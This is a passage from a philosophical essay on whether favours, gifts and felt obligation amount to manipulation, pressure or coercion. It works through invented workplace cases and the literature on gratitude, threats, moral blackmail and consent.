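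A bigger problem is that almost any plan passes the test if its target is very compliant. If Ben can't refuse anyone, Ana could tell him exactly what the coffee is for and still get her Saturday. Some influence is also completely open and arguably still manipulative. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* gives the example of American states that require women to view an ultrasound before an abortion. The image is accurate and the purpose is hardly secret. The essay, written by a supporter of abortion rights, calls the requirement deeply manipulative because it plays on guilt to change a choice the woman has already made. People who disagree about abortion will disagree about this example, but nagging and guilt trips illustrate the same problem. A plan that passes the test may therefore still involve unfair pressure, though failing it is good evidence against a plan.

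It also matters who the guests are. Noggle reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Patricia Greenspan suggests wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that those terms vary. A host whose friends have always cleaned up together is relying on terms they all know. If she invites new neighbours who think they are coming for a drink, she is relying on terms she made up herself and hasn't told them.

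### If aims do not settle what is permissible

T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), doubts that a person's intentions can decide whether an act is permissible in the way double effect requires. Markoč argues that an intention never in itself makes an act permissible or forbidden. He gives the example of someone who saves a drowning child only for praise and fame. The rescuer may not deserve much admiration, but nobody thinks it was wrong to save the child.

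Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, quotes a harder example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A patient is in such pain that death would be better for him. The only available doctor either would inject a lethal drug in order to kill him or can't tell whether she intends his death or only his relief. If permissibility depends on her intention, she is not permitted to inject the drug, and the patient must go on suffering. Thomson says this cannot be right.

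William FitzPatrick tries to defend double effect by looking at possible intentions instead of actual ones. According to Frugé, FitzPatrick thinks an act is permissible if a good person could do it for reasons that justify it, without intending anything wrong. On this view, a party is permissible whoever gives it, because a kind host could give the same one. Ana's reminder is harder to justify, since it is hard to think of a good-hearted reason for mentioning the coffee just before asking about Saturday. Frugé objects that FitzPatrick has no grounds for favouring possible good intentions over possible bad ones. A schemer could give the same party, and if that made it impermissible, the party would be both permissible and impermissible.

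Scanlon's challenge is a problem for Kamm, because she can't defend the host by appealing to the host's aims if aims don't bear on permissibility. Markoč reports that Kamm no longer accepts the Doctrine of Triple Effect. The challenge is also a problem for Liao. He objects to a plan that relies on the guests' feelings, so his objection wouldn't apply to a host who gave the same party without thinking about the washing-up, even if her guests did just as much of it. Sophie Gibert, whose view Noggle also discusses, argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. It is hard to name a right that a host infringes by expecting her friends to help.

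Liao can still say that the host does something wrong in another sense. Markoč points out that calling an act wrong may mean that one must not do it, that one deserves blame for it, or that it shows a flaw of character. Liao's talk of disrespect fits the last two meanings better than the first. Markoč also allows that a fact can matter indirectly, as when someone's bad character indicates a risk of future harm. A guest who finds out why he was invited learns what to expect next time, even if this party did him no harm.

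### Manipulating without meaning to

The hosts that Kamm and Liao discuss know their own plans, but Manne's Joan does not consciously intend her presents to make her relatives feel guilty. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to" (quoted by Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Joan poses a problem for the test of open statement because she has no plan she could sincerely state. A better test might be how she responds when a relative tells her that the presents make everyone feel bad. If she angrily denies it and sends a bigger hamper at Christmas, Manne's description looks right.

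Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by aiming to get him to do what she wants and being reckless about how she does it, even if she isn't aware of having this aim. This probably describes more people than the scheming host does, because most people who benefit from others' sense of debt never planned to, but don't look into it either.

Liao would also do better to locate the fault in recklessness than in reliance. Suppose two hosts both count on their friends to clean up. One tells her friends to leave the cleaning unless they feel like doing it, and sends home anyone who looks tired. The other sees a friend miserable at the sink, obviously staying out of guilt, and is just glad of the clean pans. Both hosts rely on their friends, but only the second is reckless, because she doesn't care how she gets the help.

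Baron thinks hosts may influence their guests, and sometimes should. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess whose opposite is failing to step in when one should, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. Noggle doubts that excess is enough to distinguish manipulation from other influence. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after being told that the arguments are unwelcome also goes too far, but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone.

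### The verdicts on Ana and Ben

Liao's objection doesn't apply to the coffee if Ana buys it out of kindness, because she wasn't counting on Ben feeling indebted. If she then asks him to cover a shift because he can't say no, the objection applies to the request. She could answer most of it by telling him that two other people have offered to cover the shift.

Sociable Ana would not buy the coffee unless she expected Ben to feel he owed her, so on Liao's view she is already manipulating him when she pays. On the narrower objection, she is not manipulating him if she only counts on him to pay next week, since she could tell him so and he would probably agree. She is manipulating him if she counts on him to work for her on a Saturday, because if she told him she expected a day's work in return for a week of coffee, he would buy his own.

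Scheming Ana is in the same position as the country-club candidate, so both versions of the objection apply to her. A follower of Scanlon could still say that it is permissible for her to buy the coffee. If Ana is wrong about her own kindness, and turns cold towards colleagues who never cover for her, Baron could say that she manipulates them without realising it.

The reminder is the strangest case for the test of open statement, because Ana now says part of her plan aloud. Ben knows that she thinks the coffee counts, but he has already drunk five cups and can't give them back. She would have had to tell him on Monday, before he drank the first one, to give him a real choice about the bargain.

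## Whether the person really owes anything

Kamm and Liao argue about what the host has in mind, but neither gives much weight to whether her guests really owe her any help, which most people would want to know. On one group of views, influence through felt obligation is manipulative when the obligation is absent or exaggerated, and not when it is real. If Ana worked a shift for Ben last month so that he could go to a wedding, and she mentions it when she asks about Saturday, she is reminding him of something he ought to take into account. If all she ever did was buy him five coffees, she wants him to feel more obliged than five coffees can justify.

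Two cases in Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* make the idea attractive. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, who thinks she should save her money, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and she should give it back. She feels guilty and returns it. He uses guilt and repetition both times, but Barnhill calls only the first case manipulation. The obvious explanation is that in the second case Janice has something to feel guilty about.

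### Getting the feeling wrong

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from eight cases that seem to have little in common, including a swindler who poses as a policeman, Iago's insinuations and a grown man who sulks until his friend gives in. He suggests that the manipulator in each is trying to lead someone astray. There are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, or fall further short than she already does.

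Ana could do this to Ben in several ways. She could lie and say that she went without lunch to pay for his coffee. She could make him feel guilty when mild gratitude would be about right. In a similar example from Noggle, Paul tries to make Peter angry with Mary for cancelling a picnic, though she had no choice and Peter has reason only to be sad. Or Ana could leave Ben's beliefs alone and change how much weight he gives them. Noggle illustrates this with a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks to get her to give his preference more weight than it should have that evening, although she already knows what he wants. Ana's reminder works in the same way, because Ben had not forgotten the coffee.

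Barnhill thinks this is nearly right but covers too much. An adviser who tells a president that a harsh policy will get him re-elected may lead him to act more selfishly than he should, but the adviser isn't manipulating him. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that typically goes against his own interests, or probably does so on this occasion. Ben's case still counts as manipulation, since people who overestimate what they owe usually lose by it.

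Claudia Mills (1995, quoted by Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) describes manipulators as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. "After all those coffees" would be one such reason for giving up a Saturday. Barnhill replies that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all, like a house seller who bakes biscuits before a viewing.

Noggle has since developed his early idea into the Mistake Account (2025), which holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. He says trickery leads someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure induces weakness of will. Ana would trick Ben by making him mistake a small debt for a large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this account doesn't capture why people experience manipulation as a violation. Ben would probably mind being misled by Ana much more than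 misjudging the debt by himself, but the difference should hardly matter to him if manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. A defender can say that causing a mistake on purpose is worse than letting one happen, but then the badness of the mistake doesn't fully explain why manipulation is bad.

### Responding badly to reasons

Other philosophers look at how the influence affects a person's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target deliberate worse. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target still reasons well.

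Renzo (2025) holds that manipulation requires interfering with how people respond to their reasons. Because of the interference, someone may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. Suppose Ben needs money and the Saturday shift pays extra, so it is sensible for him to take it. If Ana gets him to take it by inflating his sense of social obligation, he does the sensible thing for a bad reason, and on Renzo's account she has still manipulated him.

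These accounts need to specify which reasons count. Ben may have a reason of self-interest to rest on Saturday, a moral reason to repay kindness, and a practical reason to stay on good terms with someone he works beside every day. Guilt about the coffee could make him respond worse to the first reason and better to the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders settle this. For felt obligation, though, most of these definitions make the verdict depend on how much Ben really owes.

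### What if Ana thinks he owes her?

Suppose Ana sincerely believes that a week of coffee is worth a Saturday. She is wrong, but she isn't trying to mislead anyone. Noggle would not have called her action manipulative in 1996, because he judged influence by what the influencer thinks is right for the target. He compared manipulation with lying, since a liar says what she believes to be false, whether or not it is.

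The opposite case is just as awkward. Ana thinks Ben owes her nothing but tries to make him feel guilty anyway. She has forgotten that she covered for him last spring, and he does owe her a shift. She manipulates him by Noggle's early standard, but seems not to by an objective standard such as Hanna's, because his guilt is warranted.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains why Noggle chose the influencer's standard. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for how angry or ashamed someone should be. And if manipulation were judged by the target's own standard, influencers who didn't know that standard could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone.

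Werner argues that Noggle's early test excuses the wrong people. Noggle accepts that children, and some adults, do not act manipulatively when they sulk for attention they believe they deserve. Werner imagines a more extreme case, a man called Egon who is convinced that other people are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests. By Noggle's test, Egon can lie to people and play on their feelings without manipulating them. But if sympathy leads him to treat someone decently, he counts as manipulating her, because he is moving her away from what he considers ideal. Few people are like Egon, but many overrate their own generosity. If the test is right, the more Ana overrates hers, the less likely she is to be manipulative, which seems backwards.

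An objective standard also has problems. Werner finds it odd that Ana could manipulate Ben by moving him towards an attitude that both of them, perhaps after serious reflection, think is right. There may also be no exact fact about how indebted five coffees should make anyone feel. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the matter. Noggle (2018) later proposed using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective standards for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors may nudge their patients. Werner objects that this gives the word two unconnected uses.

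For favours, though, the division seems about right. Ben needs to know what he owes to decide what to do about Saturday. A friend deciding how annoyed to be with Ana needs to know what she thought Ben owed, and whether she tried to find out. If Ana has never wondered whether a week of coffee is worth a day's work, she is reckless in Baron's sense, even though she isn't lying to anyone.

### Benefits nobody asked for

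Ben never asked for the coffee, and some philosophers think this is enough to show he owes nothing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines that your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns, a day each, broadcasting music and stories. You sometimes open the window and enjoy it. Nozick says you need not give up a day to run the system when your turn comes. He argues that people cannot simply hand out benefits and then demand something in return, because anyone could then impose obligations on others by being generous.

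Butt's *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* reports that a contractor repaired David Hume's house without his consent and charged him for it. Hume objected that if this created a debt, tradesmen could go round Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and sending out bills. The article's title is Hume's description of the idea that he had to pay.

Butt thinks people can sometimes come to owe something just by receiving a benefit, though he agrees that nobody should be able to force a benefit on someone and then use the courts to collect. In his example, your neighbour leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts your hedge instead while you are on holiday. You had wanted exactly this done, at exactly this price, and had written to the same topiarist but forgotten to post the letter.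 When you get home, your neighbour comes to your door, £1,000 poorer, and you still have the envelope of cash you meant for the topiarist. Butt thinks you ought to give it to her, but he reports that audiences divide sharply over the case.

Butt is defending a principle about benefits that come from wrongdoing, so it doesn't apply directly to presents. A friend who buys Ben coffee has not suffered an injustice that he could put right. But Butt also suggests that someone who isn't convinced you have a binding obligation to pay the neighbour might still think there is something wrong with shutting the door on her, and that idea does apply to presents. A decent person does some things that others may not force her to do but may blame her for not doing. If Ben owes Ana anything for the coffee, it is probably something of this kind. Nozick's argument doesn't rule this out, because he is mainly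 concerned with people who demand payment or take it.

Ben also did more than Nozick's listener, since he took the coffee and drank it. That looks like acceptance, but we shouldn't make too much of it, because refusing a coffee that someone has already bought for you is also rude, so a person can feel obliged to accept it.

### Gifts with a purpose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* defines gratitude as the proper response to "benefits or beneficence" from a benefactor. Every coffee Ana gives is a benefit, but if gratitude is the proper response only to beneficence, meaning real goodwill, then a coffee she gives as part of a scheme may not call for gratitude.

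The Roman philosopher Seneca took this second view in *On Benefits*, where he held that a benefit consists in the giver's goodwill, not the thing given. He thought we owe nothing to someone who helps us entirely for his own sake, and compared such a person to a farmer who feeds his cattle through the winter. But if the giver was also thinking of us, it would be ungrateful to hold his own gain against him. Seneca also tells of a man saved from execution whose rescuer would not stop mentioning it. The man eventually begged the rescuer to hand him back, and said he owed nothing to somebody who had saved him in order to show him off. Seneca's rule was that the giver should forget the gift at once and the receiver should never forget it. Ben can still follow this rule by remembering what Ana gave him, even though she fails to forget it.

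Modern writers have mostly continued to link gratitude with goodwill. Fred Berger, in *Gratitude* (1975), argued that gratitude is a response to benevolence and not simply to being better off, so a present that someone gives purely to get something back does not call for it. Claudia Card, in *Gratitude and Obligation* (1988), doubted that a debtor is the right model. She thought that a grateful person is more like a trustee, who has another person's goodwill in her keeping. If she is right, people who try to calculate how many small favors equal a large one have misunderstood gratitude.

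Some philosophers set stricter conditions. *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology* reports that A. J. Simmons required the giver to make a real sacrifice, and that Robert Roberts required her to do more than she owed. On Simmons's condition, Ben would owe Ana nothing for the spare coffee that the café gave her by mistake, since she sacrificed nothing. The same work found that most competent speakers don't think gratitude requires the giver to go beyond duty, so Roberts's condition, at least, is stricter than ordinary usage.

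Even when gratitude is due, the giver may not be entitled to demand it. *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?* notes that philosophers generally think beneficiaries owe their benefactors gratitude, but that benefactors have no right to demand or insist on it. So however generous Ana was, she couldn't use her reminder to demand repayment. She might say that she would be glad of a favour, but if she says that Ben owes her one, she is claiming a right that gratitude doesn't give her.

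### What a jar of jam can justify

*Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), by the philosopher David Enoch, examines how one person can give another a reason to do something. In Enoch's example, he is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you, and you have no reason to read it until he asks you to. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. He distinguishes it from pointing out a reason you already had, and from changing the facts so that a reason you already had now applies. Jotwell, an online law journal, gives an example of the last kind, in which a new fact about money can give you a reason to spend less only because you already had a reason to keep enough for the rent. Enoch explains robust reason-giving by the asker's intentions and by existing norms, such as the norm that friends take each other's requests seriously.

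A favour can affect Ben's reasons in similar ways. It can give him a new reason, since he had no kindness to return before Ana did him one. It can draw his attention to an existing reason, if the coffee reminds him that she worked his shift at Christmas. Or it can create only the feeling of a reason, as when she presses an unwanted coffee on him and he then feels he can't say no about Saturday. Her request also gives him some reason to help, whether or not she ever bought him anything.

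An invented example with invented prices shows how these come apart. Rosa gives her neighbour Tom a jar of jam that sells for 3 dollars. A week later she asks him for something, and he feels equally unable to refuse whichever of these it is:

| Rosa asks Tom to | What it would cost to pay someone | Value of the jam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy her a carton of milk | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Drive a parcel across town | $30 | $3 | $27 |
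| Look after her dog for a week | $300 | $3 | $297 |

The jam is worth as much as the milk, a tenth as much as the drive and a hundredth as much as the week with the dog. Tom's real debt ends somewhere in the second row. There is no sharp line at 3 dollars, because it would be mean to repay a present to the cent, and a grateful man might happily do 10 dollars' worth of work for it. But gratitude can't reasonably require 300 dollars' worth. Tom feels just as obliged at that point, but he doesn't owe that much.

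The debt could also be smaller than the table suggests. First Things' *Aristotelian gratitude* quotes Aristotle as saying that the receiver should value a thing at what he thought it was worth before he had it. If Tom dislikes jam and would have paid a dollar at most, he owes Rosa about a dollar's worth of thanks. Aristotle's rule also explains why the unposted letter matters so much in Butt's example, since it proves that you thought the peacock was worth £1,000 before you got it.

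Tom may still have good reasons to take the dog. Perhaps he likes it, or Rosa is ill, or he is a good neighbour and she asked. He can check whether the jam is influencing him more than it should by asking himself whether he would have said yes without it. If so, the jam made no difference. If not, he is agreeing to a 300-dollar favour because of a 3-dollar present.

### Creating a real debt on purpose

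Someone who deliberately creates a genuine debt is the hardest case for the view that influence through felt obligation is manipulative only when the obligation is false or exaggerated. But creating such a debt is harder than it sounds. If Seneca and Berger are right, Ana's scheming motive for giving Ben coffee prevents a debt from arising, and Ben would feel grateful for goodwill she didn't have.

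A swap, however, can create a real obligation. Suppose Ben's daughter is ill and he asks Ana to work his Saturday. Ana agrees only so that he will owe her when she wants a Saturday off. He asked for the favour and knew what she would be giving up. A month later she asks him to return it, and he agrees because he owes her a shift. He does owe her one, since fairness requires it whatever her motive was. He has no false belief or exaggerated feeling, and he acts for the right reason. Neither Noggle's early account nor Renzo's gives us grounds to call this manipulation, but some people will still feel that she has manipulated him.

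Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* offers a way to defend that feeling. Mills had said that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and judge them by whether they work. Gorin points out that a good reason can work as well as a bad one, so such a manipulator will sometimes use good reasons. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives you sound arguments and sensible advice to win your trust. You end up believing what a well-informed, rational person would believe, but if you found his diary you would say that he had been manipulating you all along. In another case, Carlos tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said it even if he thought it was a disaster, because he wants her to like him.

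The same could be true of Ana. She appeals to the right reason, but she may not care whether it is the right one. Michael Klenk thinks this carelessness distinguishes manipulation from other influence. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the target.

A cautious reader might not want to rely too much on the case of the planned lie, because most of what is wrong with it is the lie itself.

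Without the lie, the man is giving good advice because he wants to be trusted, which is hardly sinister. Indifference to reasons is also very common in honest dealings. A bank that calls in a loan doesn't care whether the borrower pays out of a sense of justice, and a cheesemonger may describe his cheese truthfully only because honesty sells. Calling all such people manipulators would leave the word with little use.

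Gorin's contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion gives a better test. Someone who is trying to persuade you honestly will typically stop if she realises that her argument is unsound, even if you haven't noticed. Suppose Ana looks at the old rotas and finds that Ben already returned the favour in March and has forgotten. If she drops the request, or asks again as a plain favour, she cares enough about whether the debt is real, even though she created it on purpose. If she keeps quiet and lets him cover her Saturday, she was relying only on his belief that he owed her. If Ben really does owe her the shift, but she would have kept quiet if he didn't, that is a reason to be wary of her. It is a weaker reason to say that she manipulated him, since he got the cover he needed and gave back what he owed.

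### How much Ben owes Ana

If Ana bought the coffee out of kindness, Ben owes her some gratitude, and perhaps a few coffees. If he thinks he owes her a Saturday, the mistake is his own, and she hasn't manipulated him by asking. This changes if she notices the mistake and relies on it. Gorin argues that Mills's definition has to cover people who exploit a mistake the target is already making, as well as people who cause one. Ana could avoid the problem by telling Ben to forget about the coffee.

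Sociable Ana had both of them in mind, so by Seneca's standard Ben owes her something too, namely his share of the coffee. She can count on him to buy the next round without being manipulative, because he really does owe her that, but if she counts on him for Saturday, she is relying on an obligation he doesn't have.

If Berger is right, Ben owes Scheming Ana no gratitude for the coffees, though he might still want to pay for them. She is a manipulator on nearly all of these accounts, because she intends him to feel a debt that is mostly or entirely imaginary. The exception is Noggle's early account, on which she isn't manipulating him if she sincerely thinks the exchange is fair. Her reminder is true, but it makes Ben give five coffees more weight than they deserve, as Hansel's sulking does with Gretel. Reminding him of a shift she had worked for him would be closer to what Janice's father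 says about the stolen money.

All of this assumes that Ben misjudges how much he owes Ana. But he may know that he owes her a coffee rather than a Saturday, and still say yes because she is standing in front of him and he can't bear to say no.

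## Whether the discomfort of refusing amounts to pressure or coercion

Ben can't bear what will happen if he says no. Ana's face will fall, he will mumble something, and they will spend the afternoon at the same till. Several philosophers think that influence can be manipulative just because it makes refusing unpleasant, even if the target understands exactly what is happening.

### Pressure short of coercion

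Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he feels intimidated and thinks agreeing will help him get on with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues call such cases manipulation because the doctor neither persuades nor coerces the patient.

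Joel Feinberg puts the ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force that runs from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He draws the line between forcing people and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion. The spectrum captures the difference between Ana asking once and Ana asking every hour. But force can't be all that matters. If a friend convinces Ben that his daughter badly needs him at home on Saturday, Ben may find that argument harder to resist than Ana's request, but nobody would say the friend had manipulated him.

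On Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's account, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer deliberately uses whatever he thinks will get a yes, rather than mainly trying to convince the other person in good faith that the act makes sense by that person's own standards. Pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. Ben's friend is trying to convince him. Ana is manipulating him if she brings up the coffee because she knows it makes him uncomfortable, but she isn't coercing him, since plenty of rational people would still refuse.

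Joel Rudinow (1978) narrows the view by counting pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Ana plays on a weakness if she picks Ben out of five colleagues to take her shift because he can never say no, but not if she offers fifty pounds to anyone who will take it. Rudinow only needs Ana to treat Ben's considerateness as a weakness, even if calling it one seems unfair. The words "unable to resist" are harder to defend, since they would exclude the doctor's patient, who could have refused.

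Most of these philosophers claim only that pressure short of coercion is one way to manipulate someone, so they can agree that Ana would also manipulate Ben by lying to him.

### Is the discomfort a threat?

For Ana to coerce Ben, she has to threaten him. The standard account of threats comes from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), and Alan Wertheimer developed it in a 1987 book with the same title. A person makes a threat if she proposes to leave you worse off than some baseline unless you do what she wants. If refusing would leave you no worse off than the baseline, she has made you an offer. To find out whether Ben's discomfort makes Ana's request coercive, we therefore need to ask three questions:

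1. Is the cost of refusing something that Ana proposes to bring about if he refuses?
2. Would it leave him worse off than the baseline?
3. Is it bad enough to leave him no reasonable alternative to agreeing?

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Nozick started with what would normally happen, but he saw that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a slave owner beats a man every day and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the man does a job for him. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner morally ought to behave. Wertheimer relies mainly on a moral baseline, which depends on what the person is entitled to.

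In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) gives two cases that support the moral baseline. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In the first case, he tells the owner he will stop coming unless he is let in, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the second, he says he will spread false rumours, which would also cost it $1,000. The owner gives in both times, and no less voluntarily the second time, but Dougherty thinks his consent is valid only in the first case, because the customer is free to stay at home but not to slander the club.

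Guilt about refusing a request is not a threat from the person who made it. If Ben turns down Ana's request and feels bad all weekend, Ana hasn't done anything to him since he refused, and she never proposed to. Greenspan allows that a manipulator's implicit threat can come from the target's own psychology, but in that sense anyone who asks a conscientious person for a favour is threatening him.

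A better argument for counting guilt is that Ana has removed an option Ben used to have. Before the week of coffee, he could have refused and felt fine, and now he can't. Dougherty describes duress in much the same way, as taking away the option of refusing *and* avoiding the penalty. However, kind Ana's coffee also removes this option, and people aren't entitled to have their feelings unaffected by others' kindness. Ben has a better complaint against scheming Ana, who removed it on purpose. He still isn't coerced, because a reasonable person can put up with a weekend of guilt.

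The awkward minute at the till comes from being asked at all. Ana isn't threatening Ben with it as a penalty for refusing. Coworkers are entitled to ask each other for things, so measured against a moral baseline, Ben is no worse off than he should expect to be.

Lost goodwill is more complicated, because Ana can decide to withdraw it. Suppose she tells Ben she will stop giving him coffee if he refuses. He would be worse off than if things went on as normal, but no worse off than if he got only what he is entitled to, since he has no claim on free coffee. Nozick tentatively suggested that when these two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. Ben would prefer the coffee to continue, so on this suggestion Ana is threatening him. Her threat isn't coercive, though, because anyone could easily ignore it and buy their own coffee.

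The answers change if Ben depends on Ana. If she writes the rota and hints that people who don't help her get the late shifts, refusing could deprive him of the fair treatment at work he is entitled to. The doctor's patient may be in a similar position. He is entitled to good care whether or not he is agreeable, so if the doctor lets him believe that refusing will get him worse care, the doctor is threatening him. If refusing would only get him a curt goodbye, it is much harder to call this coercion.

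Emotional blackmail, such as a threat to end a friendship, is harder to judge. People are generally free to stop seeing each other, just as the customer is free to stop going to the club. A woman who says she can't stay friends with someone who drives drunk is setting a reasonable limit. But old friends can expect each other not to threaten to end the friendship over one Saturday. If Ana is also the only friend Ben has in town, her threat might well leave him no reasonable alternative.

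Public shaming can pass the test too. Suppose Ana says that if Ben refuses, she will tell everyone at the staff party that he drank her coffee all week and wouldn't help her. Even if every word is true, she is attaching humiliation to a choice that was his to make. In describing one explanation of what is wrong with this, *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) observes that successful coercion gets a person to pursue an end that she sees no good independent reason to pursue. Ben usually has some reason to help Ana, which is partly why giving in to her is so unlike giving in to a mugger. If he works on Saturday only to keep her quiet, giving in to her is more like giving in to a mugger.

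### Moral blackmail

In all these cases, Ben is morally permitted to refuse and only feels that he can't. But people can also create situations in which someone else really is obliged to do what they want. Keller (2016), in *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, calls this moral blackmail and defines it as a wrongful strategy in which the blackmailer intends to force someone to act by changing her circumstances so that doing anything else would be morally wrong.

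In *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, Lai (2024) adapts a case from Keller in which a man wants to go on holiday without his dog and you refuse to look after it. He leaves the dog on your doorstep and goes away, knowing that you think it is wrong to let a dog die. You now have to look after the dog, and you aren't mistaken about your duty.

Ana could do this to Ben without buying him anything. On Friday night she texts him from a train to say she has gone away for the weekend. The only other person on the Saturday shift is a new assistant who has a bad back and a delivery to unload, and the manager isn't answering the phone. Ben arguably has to go in. Definitions that require a false belief or an exaggerated feeling don't explain what Ana has done wrong, because Ben judges the situation correctly.

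Moral blackmail also differs from the usual kind of coercion, since the dog's owner leaves without threatening to do anything if you refuse. Yet Colburn's *Moral Blackmail* (2025) treats the victim as forced to act, because another person has made all the alternatives morally unacceptable. *Moral Coercion* similarly describes hostage-takers and people who use human shields as exploiting others' commitment to morality for wrongful ends. The harm from refusing need not fall on the person they are trying to control. In one of Dougherty's cases, a terrorist will blow up a city centre unless a farmer lets himself be pinched. The explosion wouldn't violate the farmer's own rights, but he can still complain that the terrorist made it depend on his answer.

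Keller thinks that moral blackmail is common in families and helps keep women and girls doing most of the work of caring for vulnerable relatives. For example, a son might stop taking meals to his father, knowing that his sister won't let their father go hungry. This fits Keller's definition if he stops in order to make her do it, but may not if he is lazy and merely counts on her to step in, since the definition requires an intention to force her. The distinction probably matters little to his sister, who cooks every night either way. Keller adds that policy makers use the same method to pass duties of care from the state to families.

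Lai argues that moral blackmail is troubling because it imposes duties unfairly, works only on people who care about doing right, and rewards the person who behaved badly. But he makes an exception for people who only add to the reasons for something the target already had to do. His example is a group of activists who locked themselves to a railway line used for exporting coal. If the mining company already had a duty to stop the trains, as Lai assumes for the sake of argument, the activists didn't take away any permissible option. Likewise, if Ben had agreed weeks ago to work that Saturday, Ana's leaving town would give him one more reason to turn up, and wouldn't be moral blackmail.

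### Saying yes to avoid being rude

Sometimes a person agrees only because refusing would be rude, even though nobody arranged the situation to make refusing awkward. Philosophers have examined this most closely in the case of sex, where it matters a great deal whether consent is valid, that is, whether it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person. Dougherty (2025), in *Social Scripts and Sexual Agency*, quotes a student, Rachel, who says she has often had sex she didn't want because it was "polite" to let the man finish. After a certain point, she says, "there is no way to get out of it without coming off as rude".

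Dougherty (2022), in *Social constraints on sexual consent*, argues that a yes like Rachel's can fail to justify what follows. On his principle, a person's consent lacks justificatory force when three conditions all hold. She consents because refusing would have some bad feature, such as being rude. She is entitled to refuse without the refusal having that feature. And she hasn't sincerely expressed that, of the options open to her partner, she most prefers going ahead.

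The principle doesn't require a threat, or even a partner who knows what is going on, and the discomfort doesn't have to be severe. In his earlier work on duress, Dougherty considered but rejected a requirement that the person couldn't reasonably resist the penalty. He thinks such a strict requirement makes sense for deciding whether pressure excuses wrongdoing, but not for deciding whether someone has given up a right. It is enough that the person said yes because of the pressure, provided she has the right kind of complaint about it.

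Whether someone's consent is valid is a different question from whether anyone manipulated her. Rachel's partner may not know that she wants to stop. If so, he isn't manipulating her, but on Dougherty's view he still lacks valid consent. Consent can also be valid even though the person who obtained it acted wrongly. Dougherty imagines a man who promised a club owner never to make even legitimate threats, and then says he will stop coming unless he gets into the VIP area. He wrongs the owner by breaking his promise, but her consent is still valid because her complaint isn't about how the threat changed her incentives.

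*Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs* (Rees and Ichikawa 2024) argues that discussions of sex focus too exclusively on consent. If that is right, someone's valid consent wouldn't show that her partner treated her well.

Dougherty proposed his principle for sexual encounters, so it would be rash to apply it directly to requests to cover a shift. Even if it did apply, its second condition would keep it from invalidating every yes given out of politeness. Nobody should have to choose between unwanted sex and being rude, but someone who won't pass the salt is being rude and can't complain if others think so. Covering a Saturday is somewhere in between. Ben is entitled to refuse without anyone thinking badly of him, but much less is at stake than in Rachel's case, and it seems too strong to say that his agreement counts for nothing.

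### Does pressure work through weakness of will?

On Noggle's Mistake Account, pressure works when and because the target acts akratically, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on weakness of will defines as acting against one's own better judgment. This fits one version of Ben's case well, in which he thinks he ought to keep Saturday free and has his excuse ready, but says "of course" anyway. Nagging often works the same way. A parent buys the phone at the tenth request despite having no more reason to buy it than at the first.

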